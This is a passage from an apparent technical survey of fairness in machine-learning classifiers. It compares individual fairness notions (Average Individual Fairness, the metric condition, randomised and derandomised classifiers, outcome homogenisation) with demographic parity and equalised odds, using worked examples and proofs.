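It is possible to search for the lowest cap that the classifiers can meet, and in theory this is much cheaper than equalising. Diana and colleagues prove that their minimax algorithm gets within ε of the lowest possible maximum error among K groups after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. With 200 people as the groups and ε = 0.05, that is about 1,060 rounds. The multipliers in this problem act as shares that add up to 1, so the algorithm doesn't need the large bound B that makes AIF-Learn slow. Finding the classifiers with the lowest average error under a given cap takes longer.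 Their bound for that problem is

(1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²) rounds,

or 64 million in the same example.

A strict cap gives a lot of influence to whoever is hardest to classify. If the classifiers can't do better than a 50% error rate for one neighbourhood, no cap below 50% is feasible, and a cap of 50% may do nothing for the other 199. The tie-breaking rule of *Lexicographically Fair Learning* would go on to lower the others' error rates. Another option is to allow exceptions, as β does in the original definition. Counting exceptions would make the problem non-linear, but a budget for the average excess keeps it linear:

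error(i) ≤ c + sᵢ, with every sᵢ ≥ 0 and the average of the sᵢ at most η.

With η = 0.005, at most 5% of the people in the data can exceed the cap by more than 10 points. Jung and colleagues use the same kind of budget for pairs. A developer could try several values of c and η and choose among the results, much as the reviewer suggested plotting the cap against the share of people who stay below it.

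A cap has the same sampling problem. Someone whose measured error rate over 50 tasks is 30% may have a true rate of 40%, so a developer who wants the cap to hold for new tasks needs either many more tasks or a margin of safety.

### Missing labels, unequal stakes and exceptions

AIF-Learn needs the true label of every person in the data on every task. This was easy for neighbourhoods, since the dataset records all the features of each one, but it is much harder for people. An advertiser can find out whether someone would click on an advertisement only by showing it to them, and a pupil can't attend 50 schools to find out where she would graduate. The missing labels also aren't random, because earlier decisions determined which outcomes could be observed. Predictions could fill the gaps, but the method would then equalise rates of disagreement with the predictions. If the predictions underrated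 a pupil, wrongly rejecting her would count as correct.

New tasks make this worse, because the algorithm needs labels for the original people for each one. The city in the example would have to find out how its original 200 pupils would have done at a school that didn't exist when they applied. Advertising is a better fit, since a company can show each new advertisement to a fixed panel of users before deciding who else should see it.

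The definition also weights each task only by how often it occurs. Suppose someone faces 99 decisions about advertisements and one about a mortgage. If the only mistake about her is a wrongly refused mortgage, her error rate is 1%. Someone else who gets the mortgage but sees one irrelevant advertisement also has an error rate of 1%, so under this definition the two are treated equally well.

A natural fix is to give task j a weight vⱼ that reflects its stakes, with weights that add up to 1, and to define a person's error rate as the weighted sum. The constraints stay linear, but a few important tasks then dominate the rate, so averaging over many tasks reduces the noise less. If the mortgage has half the total weight and the 99 advertisements share the rest, the weighted rate is about as noisy as an average over 1/Σvⱼ² ≈ 4 equally weighted tasks.

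Even with equal stakes, each person faces a limited number of decisions. If every pupil has a true error rate of exactly 20% and applies to 12 schools at random, about 7% of pupils will have no wrong decisions and about 7% will have five or more. Pupils also choose where to apply. A pupil who wants to study music may care about three schools whose classifiers are often wrong about her, even though her average error rate across all the city's schools is the same as everyone else's.

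The definition also allows a fraction β of people to be exceptions, with error rates as high as 100%. In a city of 10,000 pupils, β = 0.05 allows 500 exceptions. The definition doesn't restrict who they are, so they could all belong to one ethnic minority. If that minority made up 5% of pupils, every member could be an exception. The city could limit this by adding group constraints for the minorities it can name, since both kinds of constraint fit in the same linear program.

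### Extensions and related work

As of December 2026, no published work appears to extend AIF-Learn directly or test it independently. This is probably partly because it requires complete labels, and few public datasets record the same people's true outcomes on dozens of tasks. Later papers mostly cite the definition as one of several attempts to get closer to guarantees for individuals. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), for instance, lists it alongside subgroup fairness and approximate metric fairness.

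The idea of judging fairness over many decisions has had more success in ranking, where a search engine or marketplace repeatedly decides whose page or product appears near the top. *Equity of Attention* (2018) introduced amortised fairness for rankings, which requires that the attention each person receives over a series of rankings match their relevance, even if no single ranking achieves this. Two equally relevant sellers can't both be first, but they can take turns. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) applies the idea to income and requires

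(total income of x) / (relevance of x) = (total income of y) / (relevance of y)

for every two items x and y, so a product that is twice as relevant should earn twice as much over time.

*What's in a Query* (2025) measures unfairness by the worst-treated individual instead of adding up everyone's shortfall, and compares whole distributions of attention and relevance instead of only their averages. Comparing distributions would also matter for error rates. Suppose every school has a 20% chance of being wrong about one pupil, while for another pupil one school in five is certain to be wrong and the rest are certain to be right. Both pupils have an average error rate of 20%, so *Average Individual Fairness* treats them alike.

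A ranking system, unlike a classifier, can track how much attention it has given each seller and compensate someone who has received too little. A school that has wrongly refused a pupil usually doesn't know it, so the next school can't make up for the mistake. AIF-Learn equalises error rates through the weights it uses in training and doesn't track what has happened to a particular person. Amortised fairness is also limited when each person appears only a few times. In the StackExchange data that *Equity of Attention* used, each person appears in relatively few rankings, so people have little opportunity to take turns receiving attention.

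Other work on fairness with many tasks keeps the older definitions. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2023) trains a model on two tasks at once, one of which has data on people's demographic groups. Reducing the disparity between groups on that task often reduced it on the other task too, but not when the other was a clinical task that involved identifying patients' conditions. This is some evidence that fairness on some tasks carries over to others, but only for group averages. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* also studies models with several tasks, but it uses the constraint on pairs of similar people.

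For a single task, *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) defines "individual equalised odds" by applying equalised odds separately to each group of people with the same non-sensitive features. A man and a woman with identical records and the same true label must face the same chance of an error. The criterion would still allow error rates of 10% and 50% for the two pupils as long as their records differ.

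*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) comes closer to equal treatment for everyone on one task. Its method, VFair, tries to make the loss as even as possible across training examples without reducing the model's overall accuracy. The losses became more even, but fairness on classification tasks improved only to a limited extent. The improvement was larger on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, than on Adult. The paper suggests that the larger space of possible models for the photographs contains more equally accurate solutions for the method to choose from. When no such alternatives exist, evening out the losses has to reduce accuracy, as it did for the 200 neighbourhoods.

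## What a probability means for a person who is classified once

Averaging over many tasks doesn't help a defendant who comes before a court only once. The only violation rate specific to her is the share of the classifier's random draws that would wrongly jail her. Joseph and colleagues' condition requires that share to be the same for every innocent person.

### What equal chances require

Suppose every guilty defendant has the same record as at least one innocent defendant. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it must give both the same chance of jail. The condition requires all innocent people to have the same chance, so the guilty have it too, and the court might as well ignore the records. To do better, it needs some guilty people whose records no innocent person shares. Here the condition needs what Kearns and colleagues call strong realizability assumptions, meaning that the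 true labels must follow a rule from a family the learner knows.

Joseph and colleagues make such an assumption about loans. In each round their lender chooses among k applicants, one from each of k groups, and each group has its own unknown formula that links an application to expected repayment. The lender must ensure, with high probability and in every round, that

chance(x) > chance(y) only if quality(x) > quality(y),

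where quality is expected repayment. If the features settle the label with certainty, quality is just the label, which gives the condition on innocent people.

A lender who knew the formulas could meet this fairness condition without any loss in performance by always choosing the best applicant. A lender who is still learning has to give two applicants the same chance until it is confident which is better. These ties form chains. If the plausible ranges for Ann and Ben overlap, and so do those for Ben and Cara, all three must have the same chance, even if Cara is clearly a worse risk than Ann. When the members of each group are all alike, a fair lender choosing among k groups needs on the order of k³ rounds before it starts to do well, compared with k for an unconstrained lender. With 10 groups, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constant factors.

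When applications differ within a group, the lender must also know what type of formula to look for. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of features if repayment is a linear function of them, but it can grow exponentially if repayment requires several unknown conditions to hold at once. If the lender assumes a linear formula and the true formula isn't linear, the lender may become confident about the wrong applicant, and the guarantee then fails.

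Later versions relax other parts of the model. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) makes fewer assumptions about how many choices there are and how many the lender selects. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a 2018 version works without information about anyone's group.

### Drawing the classifier once

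A bank may not want to draw a new classifier for every decision. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) points out that randomised systems are hard to test and debug, and that people can get the result they want by trying repeatedly. If a spam filter stops each copy of a message with probability 99%, a spammer can probably get one through by sending hundreds of copies. An applicant with a 30% chance of a loan who applies five times has an 83% chance of at least one approval.

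The standard way to remove the randomness is thresholding, which approves everyone whose chance of approval is above 50%. This can undo what the randomisation achieved. If every applicant has a 51% chance, thresholding approves them all. In the earlier two-classifier example, the bank reached exact parity by using classifier 1 a quarter of the time and classifier 2 otherwise. An applicant's chance under that mixture is above 50% exactly when classifier 2 approves her, so thresholding gives the bank classifier 2 again, with its 10-point gap.

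Hashing preserves group rates much better. A hash function turns an applicant's features into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but never changes for the same features. The bank approves her if her chance of approval is at least as large as that number. The bank approves about 30% of the people who have a 30% chance, and nobody gains by submitting the same form twice.

Cotter and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, using mixtures of three to five linear classifiers that they had trained to be about equally accurate for a protected group and for everyone. Thresholding did poorly on three of the six. On held-out law school records, it changed the gap in true positive rates by up to 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for hashing.

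A fixed classifier cannot reproduce a randomised one when many people have identical features. If 20% of applicants share the same features and the randomised classifier gives each a 50% chance of approval, a fixed classifier must approve all of them or none. Cotter and colleagues prove that at least one of its rates must then differ from the randomised classifier's by 10 percentage points or more. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) connects this bound to the cases where randomised classifiers outperform every fixed one, so a bank loses the most from using a fixed classifier where randomising helps most.

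### Keeping similar people together

Hashing sacrifices individual fairness because adding a dollar to an applicant's income gives her an unrelated number. Cotter and colleagues suggest sorting similar people into clusters and hashing the cluster, so that everyone in it faces the same cut-off. Larger clusters make the treatment of similar people more consistent but reproduce the group rates less accurately.

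*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) analyses how much of a randomised classifier's fairness a fixed classifier can keep. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1, and a randomised classifier gives them chances of 48% and 53%.

| How the bank decides | Chance that the two get different decisions | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| A new draw for each applicant | 50% | Close to the intended rate |
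| A fixed cut-off at 50% | 100% | Can be far off |
| Ordinary hashing | 50% | Close if few applicants are identical |
| One random cut-off for everybody | 5% | Right on average, but one draw can be far off |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 9.5% | Close if the hash spreads people over many buckets |

Locality-sensitive hashing puts two people in different buckets with a probability equal to the distance between them, and each bucket has its own random cut-off. Two applicants in the same bucket get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between their chances. If they are in different buckets, their cut-offs are unrelated, as with ordinary hashing. When the lower chance is p and the higher one is q, the total probability of different decisions is

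(q − p) + 2 · d(x, y) · p · (1 − q),

apart from a small rounding error. In the example this is 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.48 × 0.47, or about 0.095. Since p · (1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the second term is at most half the distance. If the randomised classifier kept differences in treatment within α times the distance, the new bound is therefore α + 1/2 times the distance. Wu and colleagues take α to be at least 1, so the bound grows by at most half.

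This guarantee averages over the draw of the classifier, which the bank makes once, before anyone applies. After that, every decision is settled, and some similar people are on opposite sides of a cut-off. Wu and colleagues calculate that in a typical case there is at least a 75% chance of drawing a classifier that gives the same decision to at least 76% of pairs within distance 0.05. Even with such a classifier, up to 24% of these very similar pairs may get opposite decisions. The method also requires a metric that has a hash of this kind, which some metrics lack. The guaranteed probabilities hold only if the bank can't keep redrawing until it gets a classifier it likes.

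### Training data as a lottery

Even if a bank never randomises on purpose, some of its decisions depend on chance, because a different sample of past customers would have produced a different classifier. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by training models on different resamples of the training data and comparing their predictions about the same people. In one demonstration on COMPAS data, 100 logistic regression models all predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but split evenly on whether another would.

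Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", it equals

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 models, a self-consistency of 0.7 means a split of about 83 to 18.

In the main COMPAS experiment, Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, for each of 10 splits of the data into training and test sets. About half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so their predictions were effectively coin tosses. The average gaps in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so a model can nearly satisfy equalised odds while many of its individual predictions are arbitrary. On the Adult dataset, most people's self-consistency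 was above 0.9, but predictions about men were more arbitrary than those about women.

The results might be less extreme for a bank that retrains on new data, because each resample contains only about 63% of the original records. Most fairness datasets are also small, which makes models less stable.

Cooper and colleagues propose taking a vote among the models, and making no prediction when self-consistency is below a threshold such as 0.75. On Adult, this reduced the error from 17% to 8% among the people who still got a prediction. The error among the others would have been close to 40%. But on COMPAS, the rule would leave almost half the defendants without a prediction. Someone else must then decide their cases, and a human judge may be just as inconsistent.

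Voting and abstaining also removed most of the measured differences between groups, without any fairness constraint. Group error rates varied widely from one model to another, so researchers who train only a few models can mistake chance for bias.

### People whom every system fails

An applicant whom one bank refuses by bad luck can try another, but this doesn't help if all the banks make the same mistakes. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If the companies reject different people, every candidate still has at least two companies to choose from. If they all reject the same two, those two have none. Each company's false negative rate is 20% in both cases.

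*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this effect, called outcome homogenisation, by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven datasets, with three systems per dataset. The table shows this measure for three of the datasets.

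| Dataset and task | Error rates | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW, emotions in faces | 27%, 35%, 38% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI, sentiment in text | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

Better systems didn't help these cases much. Cases that both other systems had failed made up 27% of one system's mistakes, but only 10% of the mistakes it had corrected by the following year.

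A high ratio doesn't prove that the systems share a flaw, since some cases may be hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person. They easily labelled the sampled faces that all three systems got wrong. On skin disease images, however, dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did.

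Real job applications provide stronger evidence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Its models rejected 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, whereas independent decisions at the average rate would reject about 3% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten.

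The models could differ a lot. In a simulation in which 939 applicants applied to every position, covering 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But nobody applies to every position, and when the simulated applicants chose from a more realistic set, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

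Part of this overlap would exist without a shared vendor, because some applicants are better than others. Bommasani and colleagues try to address this by comparing their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and rejections overlapped about as much as chance would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which removed much of the variation in quality that real employers would agree on.

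Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models choose between pairs of synthetic candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, the rate would be 1.1%.

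Most of the increase came from greater agreement about things other than demographics, probably including skills and degrees, so it partly reflects better judgement. But the post-trained models also tended to share a bias against older candidates, excluding 20.1% of those over 40 compared with 14.5% of those under 40.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that shared algorithms need not exclude more people from work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without one however the employers rank them. Sharing an algorithm may change which 10, but if the rankings are random, it doesn't change anyone's chance of being among them. This argument depends on jobs being scarce. A voice assistant or a cancer test that works for one person doesn't have to fail another, so if different products make different errors, fewer people may be left without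 one that works. Even for scarce jobs, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall, although it is more accurate for any one employer.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

Suppose a bank can make one more loan and two applicants are equally good risks. A fixed rule can only separate them by something irrelevant, such as the last digit of their income. The bank can't split the loan, but it can toss a coin to give both applicants the same chance, so that people with equal claims get equal treatment. Hedden and Raghavan name the philosopher John Broome among the many theorists who think chances matter for fairness. Cotter and colleagues write that people often accept the result of a lottery if they consider the procedure fair.

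The philosopher Kathleen Creel applies a similar idea to hiring. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that she and Deborah Hellman argue that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair even when overall accuracy is high. In later work, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, she proposes that individual firms randomise which applications reach a human recruiter. She reasons that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people in their position. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having a human read an application does little good unless it changes who gets the job. They also argue that people whom an algorithm screens out still had a chance, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance of the title when the season began.

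A more general objection is that a chance is worth nothing to the loser. One applicant gets the loan and the other doesn't, whether the bank tosses a coin or picks its favourite. The natural reply is that the loser can fairly complain about favouritism but not about the coin. This is a good argument for impartial selection, but impartial selection doesn't require a new random draw for each decision. A hash function that nobody can predict or manipulate rules out favouritism just as well, and until the bank runs it, each applicant's chance is 50% as far as anyone knows.

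### Deciding a person's fate by chance

The case against chance is strongest in a criminal court. Jail isn't a scarce good that the court has to give to someone, and a defendant can demand that the decision depend on what she did. If a court picks one of two classifiers at random and only that one would have jailed her, she is in jail because of the random choice.

A defender of randomised classifiers can reply that fixed ones also depend on luck. For nearly a quarter of the defendants in the COMPAS experiment, the prediction depended on which training sample the model was given. An open lottery at least has known odds, which a court can make equal for people with the same record. But this doesn't justify adding more chance to the decision, because a court can disregard a prediction that is no better than a coin toss and look for more evidence.

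Random selection is easier to defend when a bank can't lend to everyone who would repay, provided that chance only decides between applicants with similar claims. The most accurate rules that Agarwal and Deshpande describe meet this standard, since they randomise only among people tied at the cut-off. The mixtures that the reduction produces may not meet it, because they randomise wherever their member classifiers disagree, and a strong applicant can lose to a much weaker one by chance. A bank could randomise only among applicants whose estimated probabilities of repaying are too close to tell apart, but it might then lose some of the full mixture's accuracy or parity.

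## How individual constraints compare with demographic parity and equalised odds

A bank that treats similar applicants alike can still approve far more men than women. Equal approval rates for men and women also don't prevent a bank from refusing one applicant and approving another just like her. Whether an individual constraint limits the gap between groups depends on what the constraint averages over and how the groups differ.

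### The largest gap that the metric condition allows

The metric condition of Dwork and colleagues limits the difference between two people's chances of approval to the distance between those people. They also showed that if no distance is more than 1, the largest gap in approval rates the condition permits between two groups is the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that one group's applicants would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's.

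Let S(x) and T(x) be the shares of the two groups' members who have profile x. A transport plan h(x, y) gives the amount to move from x to y, and the earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

minimise Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y), summed over all x and y,

where the amounts leaving each x add up to S(x), the amounts arriving at each y add up to T(y), and no amount is negative.

Suppose applicants have strong, middling or weak credit records. The distance is 0.2 between neighbouring categories and 0.4 between strong and weak.

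| | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group S | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Group T | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The plan with the smallest average distance moves 30% of group S from strong to weak, a distance of 0.4, so the average is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A classifier that satisfies the metric condition can therefore approve group S at most 12 percentage points more often than group T. A classifier reaches this limit if it approves strong applicants 40% of the time, middling ones 20% of the time and weak ones 0% of the time, which gives approval rates of 26% for group S and 14% for group T.

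The proof has two halves. For the upper limit, take any transport plan and any classifier that satisfies the condition, and let p(x) be the chance of approval for profile x. Since the plan accounts for every member of both groups,

rate(S) − rate(T) = Σ h(x, y) · (p(x) − p(y)) ≤ Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

The last step applies the metric condition to each pair. The inequality holds for every transport plan, including the one with the smallest average distance, so the gap can't exceed the earthmover distance.

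The other half shows that some classifier reaches the limit. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. When d is a metric, the dual of the transport problem is to choose numbers p(x) that maximise rate(S) − rate(T), subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair. This is the problem of finding the most unequal classifier the condition allows, except that the numbers need not be probabilities. But adding the same constant to all of them leaves the gap unchanged, so we can shift them until the lowest is 0. The highest is then at most 1, because no distance is more than 1, so the numbers are valid probabilities.

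If some distances are greater than 1, only the upper limit holds. The same is true of the stricter version of the condition, which compares ratios of probabilities. Dwork and colleagues left open how large the gap can be in that case.

The theorem also covers equalised odds, because S and T can be any two populations. If S is the women who would default and T is the men who would default, the earthmover distance between them is the largest possible gap in false positive rates. Suppose a metric puts people with the same true label at distance 0 and people with different labels at distance 1. The metric condition then guarantees equalised odds exactly, but the gap in approval rates can be as large as the difference in base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive).

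This protection can disappear if a small share of pairs may violate the condition, as in approximate metric fairness. For example, there might be 5,000 women and 5,000 men, where each woman is at distance 0 from a different man with the same record and all other distances are 1. The earthmover distance between the groups is 0, so the strict condition requires equal approval rates. But a bank that approves every man and no woman violates the condition for only 5,000 of about 50 million pairs, or 0.01%, so it can pass the relaxed test even though the approval rates differ by 100 percentage points.

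### Two groups in different clusters

The strict condition also allows a large demographic parity gap when the metric places two groups far apart. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, S is a minority group and T is everyone else. The metric divides people into two clusters by something like credit score, and the low cluster contains 90% of S and 10% of T. If the distance is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters, matching S's distribution to T's means moving 80% of S a distance of 1, so the gap can reach 80 percentage points.

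A lender reaches that gap by showing the high cluster a better loan offer than the low cluster. The better offer goes to 90% of T and 10% of S, which may seem fair because people who are better able to repay get better terms. A lender who wants to avoid the minority can use the same split to show the low cluster a hostile message instead of the worse offer. The message would drive away 90% of S and only 10% of T, while treating everyone in a cluster alike.

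Adding demographic parity to the metric condition prevents this, at a high price. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of the better offer in the low and high clusters. Parity requires

0.9p₀ + 0.1p₁ = 0.1p₀ + 0.9p₁,

which holds only if p₀ = p₁. The lender has to ignore credit scores altogether. A tolerance doesn't help much, because the gap between the groups is 0.8 × (p₁ − p₀). If the tolerance is 10 points, the high cluster's chance can be only 12.5 points above the low cluster's.

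When Zuo and Khalili add demographic parity to their randomised thresholds, they let each group have its own distribution of thresholds. Even then, exact parity can leave the problem without a solution. Giving everyone the same answer would satisfy parity, but a threshold that has to be spread over a range of scores may not be able to do that. They therefore replace exact parity with an adjustable limit on the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

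### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a different compromise, which they call fair affirmative action, for groups S and T that are far apart. They enforce parity and keep the metric condition within each group, but relax it between them.

A linear program first matches each member of S with a probability distribution over members of T. The matches must cover T evenly, and similar members of S must have similar distributions. Within these constraints, the program minimises the average distance between people and their matches. The lender then solves the usual individual fairness program for T alone. To decide about a member of S, it draws one of her matches and gives her the treatment that person would get. The second program can include the losses from decisions about S by adding them to the losses for the matched members of T.

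In the cluster example, the optimal matching assigns everyone in the high cluster of S to the high cluster of T. It assigns each member of the low cluster of S to the high cluster of T with probability 8/9 and to the low cluster with probability 1/9. Suppose the lender shows the better offer to everyone in the high cluster of T and to nobody in the low one.

| | Share of own group | Chance of the better offer |
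|---|---|---|
| T, high cluster | 90% | 100% |
| T, low cluster | 10% | 0% |
| S, high cluster | 10% | 100% |
| S, low cluster | 90% | 89% |

Both groups now see the better offer 90% of the time. Low-scoring members of T lose out by comparison, because they have the same credit scores as low-scoring members of S but no chance of the better offer. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on this inconsistency. Each member of S has an excess, which is the largest amount by which the difference between her treatment and that of anyone in T exceeds what their distance allows. The average excess over S is at most the average distance between matched people. Here the excess is 89 points for 90% of S and zero for the rest, so the average is 80 points, which equals the limit.

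Requiring parity and dropping all the constraints between the groups would be simpler, but it would let the lender meet its quota by choosing the weakest members of S, perhaps to build a case against lending to them in future. Matching by distance discourages this because it pairs strong members of S with strong members of T where possible. Dwork and colleagues also suggest leaving out the lender's losses on S, so that the lender has no say in which members of S do well. This could be appropriate when the lender knows little about S or has discriminated against it.

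### What equal personal error rates imply

Average individual fairness doesn't use a metric, and its implications for groups are easier to derive. A group's error rate is the average of its members' error rates. If there are no exceptions (β = 0), everyone's error rate over many tasks is within α of the common rate γ, so any group's rate is too, and the rates of two groups can differ by at most 2α. This applies to every subgroup, including those not specified in advance.

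Exceptions weaken this guarantee most for small groups. If 5% of people are exceptions and all of them belong to a minority that makes up 20% of the population, they are a quarter of that minority. With γ = 20% and α = 5 points, the minority's error rate could be as high as 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 100%, or about 44%.

Even without exceptions, the guarantee covers only the average over tasks. Suppose some schools misclassify 30% of girls and 10% of boys, and others do the reverse. Every pupil can have an average error rate of 20% across many such schools, although no school has equal error rates for girls and boys.

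Equal error rates also don't imply equalised odds, since one person's errors may all be false positives and another's all false negatives. For this reason, Kearns and colleagues also define a separate false positive rate and false negative rate for each person. If both are the same for everyone, equalised odds holds for all the tasks together. The pooled false positive rate of a group is

(false positives among its members on all tasks) / (negative labels among its members on all tasks).

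A group's false positive rate is a weighted average of its members' rates, in which people with more negative labels count for more. If every member's rate is 10%, the group's rate is 10% whatever the weights. The same argument applies to false negatives. But rates on a single task can differ between groups, as they did at the two schools.

Demographic parity doesn't follow even for the pooled tasks. Suppose everyone has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, so the true positive rate is 80%. If the correct answer is positive 50% of the time in one group and 20% of the time in another, the selection rates are

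0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

For a single task, giving everyone with the same true label the same chance of a positive decision implies equalised odds. It doesn't imply demographic parity, for the same reason as above.

### Why group criteria don't protect individuals

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds but violate the individual constraints. In the society of blue and green people, a classifier jailed every innocent blue man and green woman and no other innocent person. If it also jails everyone who is guilty, and guilt is equally common in all four combinations, both demographic parity and equalised odds hold by race and by gender. But an innocent blue man goes to jail while an innocent green man with an identical record goes free. If this happens on every task, the blue man's false positive rate is 100% and the green man's is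 zero. The classifier therefore violates the metric condition (for a metric that ignores race and gender), the requirement of equal chances and average individual fairness.

The problem can also arise within a single group. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two nearly identical applicants from the same group, where the classifier approves one and refuses the other. The group's approval rate depends on how many members the classifier approves, not which ones.

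Dwork and colleagues describe how an employer can hire equal shares of two groups but choose the wrong members of one. Suppose the most talented members of the first group go into science and those of the second go into finance. An employer who recruits only from finance may then miss the best candidates from the first group. Dwork and colleagues also mention firms that make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. The metric condition makes it harder to choose weak minority candidates deliberately, because the employer would also have to favour similar candidates from the majority.

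Lv and colleagues point out that individual fairness can change how applicants behave. If similar people must get similar decisions, an applicant can improve her chances by copying someone the bank has approved. Any deterministic classifier that uses only the record will approve an exact copy of an approved record, whatever fairness constraint it satisfies. Under individual fairness, a near copy is also likely to succeed.

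### Demographic parity against equalised odds

The two group criteria also conflict with each other when base rates differ. Under equalised odds, the gap in selection rates is

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

Exact parity therefore requires either equal base rates or TPR = FPR. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. Of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of the 2,000 young workers. The table compares three classifiers, with the rate for experienced workers first.

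| Classifier | True positive rates | False positive rates | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

A satisfies both criteria but is no better than choosing at random. B satisfies only equalised odds, and C satisfies only parity. Better information about applicants would not remove the conflict between the two criteria. To select 30% of young workers, the bank has to select 600 people, of whom at most 200 would repay. It must therefore select at least 400 of the 1,800 who would not repay, a false positive rate of at least 22%. Among experienced workers, a perfect classifier could select 1,800 people with no false positives.

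Bargh and colleagues also describe the conflict geometrically. On a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, all the classifiers that select a given share of a group lie on a straight line. If the selection rate is 30%, the true positive rate falls along this line by 2 points for each point the false positive rate rises for experienced workers, and by 9 points for young workers. The two lines cross only where the true and false positive rates are both 30%.

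With a tolerance, a classifier can approximately satisfy both criteria. Base rates here differ by 23 points, so under equalised odds and a parity tolerance of 10 points, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.10/0.233, or 43 points. Classifier B, with a TPR − FPR of 40 points, is just inside the limit, but a much better classifier would exceed it.

Equalised odds also conflicts with predictive parity. In the example with selection rates of 45% and 24%, the positive decision is right for 89% (40/45) of the people selected in the first group and 67% (16/24) in the second. Leaving aside degenerate classifiers, the groups can have the same true positive rate, false positive rate and precision only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This is why a slight improvement to the COMPAS tool could not have satisfied both sides in the dispute over it.

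Anti-discrimination law mostly examines selection rates. If classifier B were choosing job applicants, the lower rate would be 78% of the higher one, slightly below the 80% minimum in the US four-fifths rule. That rule is a rough test for disparate impact, which an employer may be able to justify as a business necessity. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but it left the employment statute in place, and workers can still sue under it. The statute also forbids separate test cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out some ways of moving from B to C. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* compares individual unfairness to the legal concept of disparate treatment. The test in EU law is whether a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason, and there is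 no general ratio. According to Bargh and colleagues, a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for a check equivalent to demographic parity when an organisation uses profiling to choose whom to investigate. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the EU's AI Act will require developers of those systems to look for bias in their data, but it doesn't prescribe a parity measure. As of late 2026, neither the US nor the EU has a general rule that error rates must be equal.

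### Which criterion implies which

The table shows what each condition implies if it holds exactly. "Base rates match" leaves out the exception for classifiers with TPR = FPR. Neither group criterion implies any of the individual conditions.

| Condition | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Metric condition for every pair | Gap at most the earthmover distance between the groups | Gaps at most the earthmover distance between members with the same true label |
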